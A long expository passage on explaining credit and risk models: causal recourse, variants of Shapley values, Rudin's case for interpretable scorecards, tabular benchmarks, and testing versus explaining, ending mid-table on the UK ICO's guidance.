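Suppose an applicant's debt would fall if she raised her income. The bank's counterfactual describes a person with a high income and high debt, who scores 50. With a higher income and the lower debt that would follow, she would score 80. The counterfactual is correct about how the model scores those inputs, but it underestimates the score she would get on her next application if she raised her income.

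Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, base their case for a causal approach on this difference. In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings. The total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000 instead of the $25,000 implied by the salary counterfactual.

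Ignoring the connection can also make advice fail. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If we change income alone, a raise of 0.5 is enough. People who earn more usually spend more, however. If each extra unit of income brings α units of extra spending, the raise she needs is

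$$\delta = \frac{0.5}{1 - \alpha}$$

When α is 0.5, she needs a raise of 1, twice the raise given by the simple counterfactual. When α is 0.8, she needs 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise will get her the loan.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore replace the search for the nearest file with a search for the cheapest action:

$$A^* = \arg\min_{A}\; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

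Here *h* is the decision and $x_A$ is the person's file after the action *A* and everything that follows from it. To work out $x_A$ in the salary example, we proceed in three steps:

1. Find what the known relationship leaves unexplained. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of her savings must have come from somewhere else.
2. Set the salary to its new value of $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Thirty percent of $85,000 is $25,500, and adding the $2,500 gives savings of $28,000.

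The first and third steps require a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each fact to every fact it directly affects. Without one, nobody can tell which columns will change when she acts. Karimi and colleagues prove that if she changes just the features named in a counterfactual, she is guaranteed to end up with the file it describes only if those features affect none of the others.

The graph also helps with the objection that people can't act on some counterfactuals. Earlier methods ruled out changes that nobody can make, such as a different race or a lower age. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that nothing can change, such as race, from features that people can change only indirectly, such as credit score. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise if they save more. Excluding credit score would therefore discard useful advice, but telling people to change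 it directly wouldn't help them.

The researchers tested the approach on German credit records. The model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a bad risk. In the nearest counterfactual, he was six years older. Under the causal method, he could instead wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42 percent less effort by the researchers' measure. Across 50 refused people, actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals took 39 percent more effort on average than the causal ones with one type of model, and 65 percent more with another. These figures depend on the graph the researchers drew and on how much effort they assigned to a year of waiting, and nobody in the data set actually followed the advice.

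### Why causes are hard to establish

Two quantities can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which both go up in hot weather. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales figure raises the prediction. But ice cream sales don't cause drownings, so banning ice cream wouldn't prevent any.

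Cheng and colleagues ask when the two kinds of cause coincide. They prove that a feature whose change alters the prediction, on average, is a direct world cause if several conditions hold:

- The data include every direct cause of the outcome.
- No feature is itself a consequence of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The statistical relationships in the data match the causal ones, with no effects that happen to cancel out.

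Few credit models could meet the first condition. If a direct cause is missing from the data, features that stand in for it also alter the prediction. The phone type in the furniture shop's data probably does this, standing in for income, which the shop never sees. Statistical tests can remove some of these false causes, but not all. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the causal reading fails altogether if a direct cause is missing and nothing stands in for it.

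Even a correct graph would not guarantee that advice works, because it shows which facts affect which but not how. In a loan version of the problem, suppose that half of low earners and half of high earners have high debt, even in an experiment that assigns incomes at random. Income may affect nobody's debt, or a higher income may clear the debts of half the people and lead the other half to borrow. Both accounts fit all the data. After a raise, our applicant would score 50 under the first account, because her debt would stay high, and 80 under the second, because the raise would clear it.

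*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result with a similar pair of models. If an action has further effects, nobody can in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations that connect the facts, however much data they have. This is because a counterfactual concerns what would have happened to this person under the same circumstances, which nobody ever observes.

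The proposed remedy is to settle for a high probability of success. One method averages over many sets of equations that fit the data. The other estimates an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant, without assuming a form for the equations. In tests on artificial and partly artificial loan data, both gave more reliable advice than methods that relied on a single best guess. Both still need someone to supply a causal graph.

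Recourse is also uncertain because a person's circumstances can change between decisions. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim compare it to retaking an exam. A student who fails and then attends office hours has the same ability on the second attempt, but her sleep and stress may differ. Earlier causal methods predict what she would have scored on the first attempt if she had attended office hours, but she wants to know how she will do on the second. Plečko and colleagues give methods for estimating this from ordinary data when hidden conditions are stable enough, and better methods for use with records of the same people before and after they acted. A bank would have such records if it kept the files of people who reapplied.

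Wachter and colleagues see these difficulties as a reason to leave out causal models. A bank would have to build an accurate model and then explain it to the public, which they consider extremely hard and possibly irrelevant. Their approach seems right for contesting a decision. But for advice about what to do next, leaving out the causal model amounts to assuming that no fact affects any other, which is often plainly false.

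### Credit for an input that the model never uses

The same problem arises within feature attribution. Shapley values are *marginal* when the software fills in missing features from everyone in the data, and *conditional* when it uses only people who share the applicant's known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues show what is at stake with a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them:

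$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Each input is 0 or 1, the two are always equal, and both values are equally likely. For the case where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Inputs that we know | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| only x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. In the conditional version, if we first learn that x₂ is 1, we also know that x₁ is 1, so the expected output rises by 0.5. If we already know x₁, learning x₂ adds nothing. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is the average over these two orders, 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂. In the marginal version, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0. The input that the model does use, x₁, gets 0.25 in the conditional version and 0.5 in the marginal one.

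Janzing and colleagues think that 0 is the right answer. They distinguish a fact about a person from the value that someone types into the computer. The two usually match, but someone could type a different x₂ without changing x₁. Filling in the missing features from everybody therefore gives exactly the average effect of setting an input. This requires no knowledge of causes in the world, because the only causal claim is that inputs determine outputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but Kernel SHAP fills in missing features from everybody because that is easier to compute, and on this view it is also more correct.

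Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. When the approach fills in x₁ from x₂, it treats x₂ as if it caused x₁, and it does the reverse when it fills in x₂ from x₁. It therefore turns one correlation into two causal effects that run in opposite directions, and averages them.

### The argument from proxies

The case for 0.25 is clearer if x₁ is an applicant's neighbourhood, x₂ is her ethnic group, and the two match perfectly. The bank's model uses only the neighbourhood, so the marginal value for ethnicity is 0, and ticking a different ethnicity box on the form would change nothing. Yet the bank approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. An applicant who asked whether her ethnicity had counted against her would learn very little from the 0.

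*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a debate about indirect influence. Some people think a feature influences a model if the other features carry the same information. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so shut out the ethnic minorities who lived there. People who hold this view see it as an advantage that conditional values can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't affect the output.

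Conditional values are a rather blunt tool for detecting proxies, however. They would give 0.25 to any feature that always matched the neighbourhood, whether it was ethnicity or the colour of the local buses. They also depend on which columns we include. Suppose the bank's file contains a second column that is an exact copy of the debt column. Against the average of the four kinds of applicant, our applicant's conditional values change as follows:

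| Features in the explanation | Income | Debt | Copy of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | −17.5 | −7.5 | |
| Income, debt and the copy | −16.7 | −4.2 | −4.2 |

The bank's decisions haven't changed, but the original debt column now appears to matter less, the two debt columns together appear to matter more, and even income's number has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that if only one of the columns were sensitive, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures.

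For an applicant who suspects discrimination, a comparison of approval rates between groups would be more informative than either Shapley value. Wachter and colleagues similarly expect that large-scale statistical analysis will usually be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions, including those from their own method.

### People who could not exist

Marginal values also have a drawback: filling in missing features with values from everyone in the data can create people who could not exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses age and whether someone has a driving licence. In a place where nobody under 16 can hold a licence, mixing the two columns will produce 14-year-olds with licences. Kumar and colleagues give a mathematical example in which one feature is always the product of two others. Changing any one of the three alone almost always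 produces an impossible row.

The model has never seen such cases, so its outputs for them are little better than guesses, but the attributions average them in. Kumar and colleagues describe research in which developers used this weakness to hide discrimination. The developers' model discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the unrealistic rows that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made it look fair.

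Rozenfeld thinks this is a practical problem of sparse data that developers can at least partly fix, but that the conditional approach is wrong in principle. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22. The choice is easier if, as Chen and colleagues argue, it depends on what the person asking wants to know. Anyone who chooses marginal values should still check for impossible rows.

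Counterfactuals have the same problem when they change one feature and leave the rest unchanged. In the law school example, the first search treated race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, as an ordinary number and produced values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. With images, a change too small for people to see can make a network label a picture as something else, apparently because the altered picture is slightly outside the range of real ones. This picture is the nearest case with a different output, but it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered case has to be possible as well as close, and that researchers don't yet know how to ensure this for images.

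### Causal Shapley values

If ignoring the links between features is misleading and reading causes into correlations is too, a natural repair is to supply the causes. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do so by changing one part of the Shapley calculation, the expected output when we know only the features in a set *S*:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

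The word *do* means that we set those features to the applicant's values and, as in recourse, update the features that depend on them. Features that are merely correlated with them stay the same.

To see the effect, suppose that half the people in the bank's town have a high income and low debt, and the other half have a low income and high debt. Nobody is in between. The average score is 50, and our applicant's 20 is 30 points lower. Here is how each version divides those 30 points:

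| Version | Assumption about causes | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none needed | −20 | −10 |
| Conditional | none stated | −15 | −15 |
| Causal | income affects debt | −22.5 | −7.5 |
| Causal | debt affects income | −12.5 | −17.5 |
| Causal | something else affects both | −20 | −10 |

In the third row, setting income to low also makes debt high, so the expected score falls from 50 to 20. If debt is already high, setting income to low takes the score from 35 to 20. Income's value is the average of these drops of 30 and 15, which is 22.5. Heskes and colleagues also show how to split such a value into direct and indirect parts. Here, 20 of the 22.5 points come from income itself and 2.5 from its effect on debt.

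Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The season affects the temperature, but the model uses only the temperature. Marginal values give the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter. Causal values give the season some of the credit. They argue that this is closer to how people explain things, because people compare what happened with what would have been normal. Marginal values also give no credit to root causes that act only through other features, such as a gene that raises the risk of a disease through its effect on something a doctor measures.

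Causal Shapley values keep the properties that made Shapley values attractive, including that the features' credits add up to the total being explained and that interchangeable features get equal credit. An alternative version gives up equal credit and counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the town where income affects debt, income would get all 30 points and debt would get 0. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two should depend on context, since people sometimes weigh several possible scenarios and sometimes blame whatever came first.

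The last three rows of the table describe the same people with the same incomes, debts and scores, and differ only in the assumed graph. The bank can't tell from its records which row is right. A causal Shapley value is therefore only as reliable as the assumed graph, and a bank that reports one should publish the graph as well. Kumar and colleagues see this dependence on outside knowledge as a serious limitation of a closely related method. Rozenfeld replies that leaving the causes out only replaces stated assumptions with hidden ones. He has a point, because the −15 for each feature in the conditional row is exactly the average of two accounts, one in which income is the root cause of everything and one in which debt is.

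The applicant can't learn what to do from a causal Shapley value, even a correct one. Debt's value of −7.5 is an average over feature orderings. If she paid off the debt while her income stayed low, she would gain 10 points and still not get the loan.

### Advice that expires

The applicant may need two years to find a better-paid job, and by then the bank may have a new model. This is probably the most serious practical objection to recourse, and much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 deals with it.

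Following the advice can also make it obsolete. If the furniture shop told customers that iPhone users get better scores, some would borrow an iPhone to place an order. The phone type would then predict less about who pays, and the shop's next model would give it less weight. Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026) analyse this mathematically in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* and find that advice that ignores causes can lead people to make large changes that don't improve their ability to repay. The model becomes less accurate, and the advice stops working once the lender retrains the model. Advice based on causes reduces this gaming in their analysis and in experiments on real and partly artificial credit data.

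*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes the condition more precise. Problems can arise when people act on features that are effects of the outcome rather than causes, such as a badge that reliable borrowers tend to have. Such actions change what the feature indicates about people, and in one of the paper's examples, a whole group of those who follow the advice are then refused. Without extra assumptions, only recourse that aims to improve the real outcome, such as by making borrowers more likely to repay, is guaranteed to remain valid after people follow it. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse that aims only at a better score lack that guarantee.

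This result strengthens the case for causal explanations but also narrows it. A graph of how features affect one another is enough to predict the applicant's next score under the present model. To know whether the advice will last, the bank also has to know what makes people repay, which is harder to determine and which its model may not capture.

Other researchers try to make the advice itself last longer. Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, train a system to recommend changes that should remain sufficient for a set period, even as other applicants receive advice and adapt to it. In simulations, the system balanced feasibility and lasting validity better than existing methods did. But adding a safety margin usually means asking more of the applicant. If the bank expects its cut-off to rise, it has to tell her to aim higher than today's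 model requires.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that this leaves the whole burden on individuals. Several models often predict about equally well, so a bank replacing its model could choose one that still approves the people who followed its earlier advice. The bank would then take on some of the burden of its own change. But this helps the applicant only at the bank that advised her, because another lender would have no obligation to honor that advice.

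## The case for simpler models or for testing instead

If several models predict loan default about equally well, a bank could choose one that its applicants can read, and nobody would need a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who has worked on models for medicine, criminal justice and lending, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should choose readable models for all high-stakes decisions. Other critics of explanations, many of them in medicine, would keep the complex models and put the effort into testing them.

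Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 facts about a person, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
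- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On the county's data, they and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

### Why a simpler account is wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model in every case, an organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. If the organisation still needs the model, a simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases.

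Suppose the bank keeps its loan formula secret and publishes a stand-in that awards fixed points for income and fixed points for debt. Low debt is worth 10 points to someone with a low income and 30 to someone with a high income, so no fixed number is right for both. The closest stand-in misses every score by 5:

| Income | Debt | Real score | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 20 | 15 |
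| low | low | 30 | 35 |
| high | high | 50 | 55 |
| high | low | 80 | 75 |

The rule "approve if income is high" reproduces all four of the bank's decisions, though not its scores. By Rudin's reasoning, the bank should use this rule instead of its formula. A refused applicant would then know the full reason for the refusal.

A stand-in can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, using a linear stand-in that included race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a stand-in can use race to imitate scores that COMPAS computes from those two. Her point about what COMPAS computes is fair, but it doesn't address the concern that age and criminal record may act as proxies for race.

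Supporters of feature attribution can answer that they aren't trying to copy the model. The Shapley values of −40 and −20 correctly divide the applicant's 60-point shortfall by a stated rule, even though they can't be used to predict anyone else's score. I think this answers the claim that every explanation must be false. It doesn't answer Rudin's other complaint, that an explanation can leave out too much to be useful. She shows two heat maps of one photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. They look almost identical because they show which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them.

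### Scorecards and additive models

A *scorecard* is a short list of facts with whole-number points. Rudin prints one for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for two or more earlier arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. Two more lines add a point each for other facts about earlier arrests. The risks printed for each total *s* fit this formula:

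$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-1)}}$$

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests and nothing else on the list scores 2, which means a risk of 73 percent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 27 percent. Both can check the total by hand and see what the list omits, such as whether they have a job.

Doctors have written hundreds of scorecards themselves, but choosing and rounding the points by hand tends to cost accuracy. Rudin wants software to do it. Her programs look for the model *f* that minimises

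$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

Size is the number of rules or lines. In CORELS, the error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong, so if λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 percent of all past cases to be worth adding. There are an enormous number of possible lists, and the search is practical only because mathematical shortcuts rule out most of them. The search for Broward County took less than a minute.

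Scorecards are crude about quantities like salary, where a person just below a cut-off gets the same points as someone far below it. A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with curves:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that converts one feature into a contribution. Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 45 points. For one applicant, the income curve gives −20 for a salary of 18,000 and the debt curve gives −8 for debts of 12,000, so the score is 17. These contributions look like attributions, but they are the numbers the model adds to compute the score. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes such explanations as exact.

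Modern versions differ mainly in how software finds the curves. According to *FlagGAM* (2026), Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) build them from many small decision trees, while neural additive models train a separate neural network for each feature. Some versions, like the loan formula, also allow a few interactions between pairs of features. The bank can print "high income together with low debt: 20 points" on its own line, so nobody has to decide how to divide those points between income and debt.

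Additive models have done well in credit scoring. In 2018 the scoring company FICO asked entrants in a competition to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that black boxes did no better than readable models on FICO's data.

### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

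$$\{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here *F* is the collection of models considered, *L* is a model's error, *f\** is the model with the smallest error, and ε is the extra error we will accept. A bank has too few past loans to single out one model. If the set of models within that margin is large and varied, Rudin expects some of them to be close to a simple function, which would then be in the set too.

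This gives a bank a reason to look for a simple model, but doesn't guarantee that it will find one. Measuring the set directly is hard, but *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) found in experiments that when the set was large, most standard methods performed about equally well and accurate simple models existed. A bank can therefore start by running several standard methods, which is easy, and search for a readable model if the results are close. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) counts the good models among decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and argues that they make up a larger share of the simpler classes.

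Models in a large Rashomon set can disagree about individuals. A bank that chooses between two equally accurate models may therefore be choosing whether a particular applicant gets her loan, and accuracy gives the bank no basis for that choice.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, though she limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan file. In her work on New York's electrical grid, machine learning methods differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again.

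Some broader comparisons support her view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe a recent comparison of additive models as strong evidence against the trade-off. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but no black boxes for comparison. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes, so a bank would have to try several. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

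The newest rankings are less kind to simple models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and set up a public leaderboard. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win about 91 percent of its comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a recent version of the leaderboard, which includes their own company's model. The last column here follows from the ratings:

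| Method | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 18% |
| EBM | 1,254 | |
| LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees | 1,411 | 71% |
| TabPFN-3.5, a neural network trained in advance on other tables | 1,859 | 97% |

Elo ratings measure how often a method wins, not by how much. The leaderboard also measures the size of the gaps. On average, the best method for each dataset would cut the EBM's error by 20.6 percent and LightGBM's by 17.1 percent. So the EBM often loses to LightGBM, but usually not by much. It trails the best methods by more, and the leaderboard's EBM is a blend of several EBMs, which is harder to interpret than a single one.

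Rudin would object that such rankings use fixed datasets, while her argument is about analysts who improve the data as they go. Erickson and colleagues accept part of this, saying that they tested the methods without constructing better features and that better features could change the ranking. Even so, "myth" now seems too strong. With typical tabular data, a bank that insists on a readable model should expect to lose some accuracy, and it has to measure how much.

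The loss is greater with images and free text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. A model that adds up one number per word must give the same score to "she never paid late but defaulted" and "she paid late but never defaulted", which contain the same words. Rudin concedes that deep networks brought major gains with images. As an alternative, her group built a network that compares parts of a picture, such as a sparrow's head or throat, with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on, though harder to train. It is only partly readable, because a person can see which throat the network matched but not how it measured the similarity.

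Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule seems easier to defend because it requires no assumption about how the comparison will turn out.

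### Keeping the black box and explaining it

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends the combination that Rudin rejects. It reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so a perfect model scores 1. The additive model falls short of that by 0.100 and the black box by 0.083. The additive model's makers rightly call this difference a real loss in performance.

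The study then builds a new predictor using only the black box's explanations. On the study's datasets, this predictor did almost as well as the black box, so the explanations kept most of the information that the black box uses. This suggests that an organisation can have the black box's better predictions and still learn most of what a readable model would have shown.

The researchers point out that an explanation that scattered its information over forty features would pass the test but be useless to anyone reading it. Rudin warns that people who explain a black box have two models to debug, and the researchers ran into this problem too. The obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, and they had to write a special check to prevent it.

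### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors used aspirin to relieve pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because patients got better.

Treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the trial ended early.

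People who favour testing argue that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, and that knowledge of whether it works is more reliable. Suppose a readable model misses 12 cancers in every 1,000 patients and an unreadable one misses 8. A hospital that chose the readable model would have to justify the four extra missed cancers to the patients who had them. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that some writers on clinical software also think performance matters more than explanation, as long as someone has shown that the outputs are accurate.

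They also argue that an explanation adds a second thing that can be wrong, so a doctor has to question both the prediction and its explanation. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor has to guess whether the network responded to a tumour or to a mark left by the scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* likewise warns that many explanation techniques may add uncertainty about how to interpret a result instead of removing it.

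In place of explanations, this approach asks for something like the approval of a drug:

1. Developers state the exact task and the patients it covers.
2. They test the system on data from varied settings and find out where its accuracy breaks down.
3. Hospitals compare it with usual care in a trial that measures outcomes patients care about.
4. After release, they keep auditing it and use it only for the tasks it has passed.

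Supporters of testing read the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. They think the low risk score for asthmatics was right *under the usual care*, and the mistake was planning to use it to decide who could go without that care, a use nobody had tested.

That seems correct, but the researchers noticed the mismatch because they could read a rule. An accuracy test on the same records would have given the model a higher score for it. A trial that sent low-risk patients home could have exposed the problem, but it would have had to include asthmatics among them.

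Rudin gives a similar example, in which researchers found that a network for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which appears on images from portable machines. Such a network can do well in one hospital and fail in another with different equipment. Tests at several hospitals would reveal the drop in accuracy, but someone would still have to look inside the network to find the cause. Rudin says that even an explained black box would have revealed this fault, which is a considerable concession to post-hoc methods, at least as tools for developers.

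### What an average cannot show

Suppose tests show that a bank's model is right for 95 percent of applicants. It is then wrong for 50 in every 1,000, and an applicant who has been refused can't tell from this figure whether she is one of them.

The bank can't easily tell either, because it mainly monitors the people it approved and never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns which of its patients recovered. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker here because a patient and a doctor want the same result, while a refusal serves the bank at the applicant's expense. She therefore has more reason to ask why she was refused.

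A model's accuracy doesn't show that those grounds are lawful. If ethnicity predicts default in the bank's records, a model that uses it may be more accurate in tests than one that doesn't. Testers can check for this by comparing approval rates between groups, or by changing the ethnicity on one applicant's file and running the model again. The second test also gives a counterfactual explanation of that applicant's case, so testing and explaining overlap more than either side suggests.

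A well-tested model can also receive the wrong facts. COMPAS uses more than 130, and typing errors seem to be common. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance that a file contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

A defendant can check five lines on a scorecard, but with COMPAS he would have to check every entry without knowing which ones mattered. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, which judges are supposed to take into account separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see the omission on a printed scorecard.

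People who favour testing can reply that appeals correct individual mistakes. A loan officer could review a refused application afresh without knowing anything about the model. This would help, but it repeats the work the bank bought the model to avoid, and applicants who don't know the grounds for a refusal can't challenge them. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, worries that explanations won't solve this problem if the organisation chooses them, since it has an interest in calming people. He favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because organisations can explain them reliably and faithfully.

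### A readable model can still mislead

A scorecard that adds a point for being under 25 doesn't show that youth causes crime, or even that young people commit more of it, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Being able to read the model may encourage people to draw these conclusions anyway. Rudin herself distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and claims only the first for interpretable models.

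The town where everyone has either a high income and low debt or a low income and high debt shows how little the arithmetic can settle. The bank's formula gives the first group 80 points and the second group 20. Three simpler models give everyone in town exactly the same scores:

| Model | Reason for the 60-point gap | Score if she pays off her debt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 60a | income | 20, refused |
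| 20 + 60b | debt | 80, approved |
| 20 + 30a + 30b | half each | 50, approved |

Each of these models is simple enough for a child to follow and shows exactly how it calculates its result. No test on the town's records can distinguish them. Yet an applicant who asks what counted against her gets a different answer from each of the three, and whether paying off her debt would get her the loan depends on which model the bank happened to pick. To find out whether paying off the debt would make her more likely to repay the loan, the bank needs evidence from people whose debts changed while their incomes stayed the same, and the town's records contain none.

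## The case for fitting the explanation to the stakes, the data and the audience

A bank that switches to a readable scorecard still has to decide what to put in a refusal letter. It could print the whole scorecard, give the two main reasons, or tell the applicant what to change. People who favour a flexible approach think none of these is always right, and that attributions, counterfactuals, readable models and test results each suit some situations and fail in others.

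*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake, and she has no time to read anything longer. An investigator who later asks why the car failed needs a detailed record of how it processed the scene. An engineer would also need more than the driver's warning to repair the car.

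Both explanations concern the same system and the same event, so studying the model more closely won't show which is better. But if the right explanation always depends on the situation, an organisation can defend almost any explanation it gives. Organisations therefore need a method for choosing, and researchers and regulators have proposed several.

### Context, tools and costs

*Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, a shorter version of the same work by Beaudouin and colleagues, sets out three steps.

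1. Describe the context: who will read the explanation and how much time they have, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether users or safety inspectors need an explanation before they will accept the system.
2. Find out which tools are available. These include post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, and hybrid systems that combine machine learning with rules written by people.
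3. Choose what to show, taking the costs into account.

The third step covers both global and local explanations. A global explanation can be a kind of user's manual that describes the system's purpose, data and known weaknesses, or it can include the source code and training data. Beaudouin and colleagues think a manual is enough in most cases, but that a lawsuit over a serious accident could justify releasing the code. A local explanation can be a short list of factors, a tool that lets people try different inputs, or a complete log of the decision.

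They count seven kinds of cost:

- designing a separate explanation for each application
- losing accuracy, if the organisation chooses a simpler model
- storing logs of decisions, which conflicts with the privacy principle of deleting data early
- revealing trade secrets
- helping people to game the system
- setting precedents, since a bank that tells one applicant a high income would have been enough may have to treat the next applicant the same way
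- delaying the product

Their rule is that an explanation's total benefits to society should exceed its total costs. Explaining a music recommendation has little benefit, but explaining the image recognition in a self-driving car has a large benefit because it could reveal the cause of a crash.

This rule excludes wasteful explanations but doesn't pick out a single level of explanation. Suppose a letter with reasons brings benefits worth 50 at a cost of 10. Adding a counterfactual raises the benefits to 90 and the cost to 30, and adding a full log raises them to 100 and 80. The benefits exceed the costs for all three options, although the second has the largest surplus. Beaudouin and colleagues leave applying their steps to real cases for future work, which would require someone to put a value on benefits such as an applicant's discovery that the bank had mistyped her income.

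### Which kind of explanation

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is guidance for organisations from the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and its national institute for data science and AI (The Alan Turing Institute). It focuses more on what kind of thing to explain than on how much to explain. It distinguishes six types of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, whether it was fair, how safe and reliable the system is, and what impact the decision will have. A feature attribution mainly helps explain the rationale.

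The ICO's *Task 1*, one part of the guidance, advises organisations to start with rationale and responsibility, add other types as the case requires, and document their reasons. A system that sorts complaints for a luxury goods shop has much less to explain than one that sorts patients in critical care. Five factors guide the choice, according to the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*:

| Factor | How it affects the explanation |
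|---|---|
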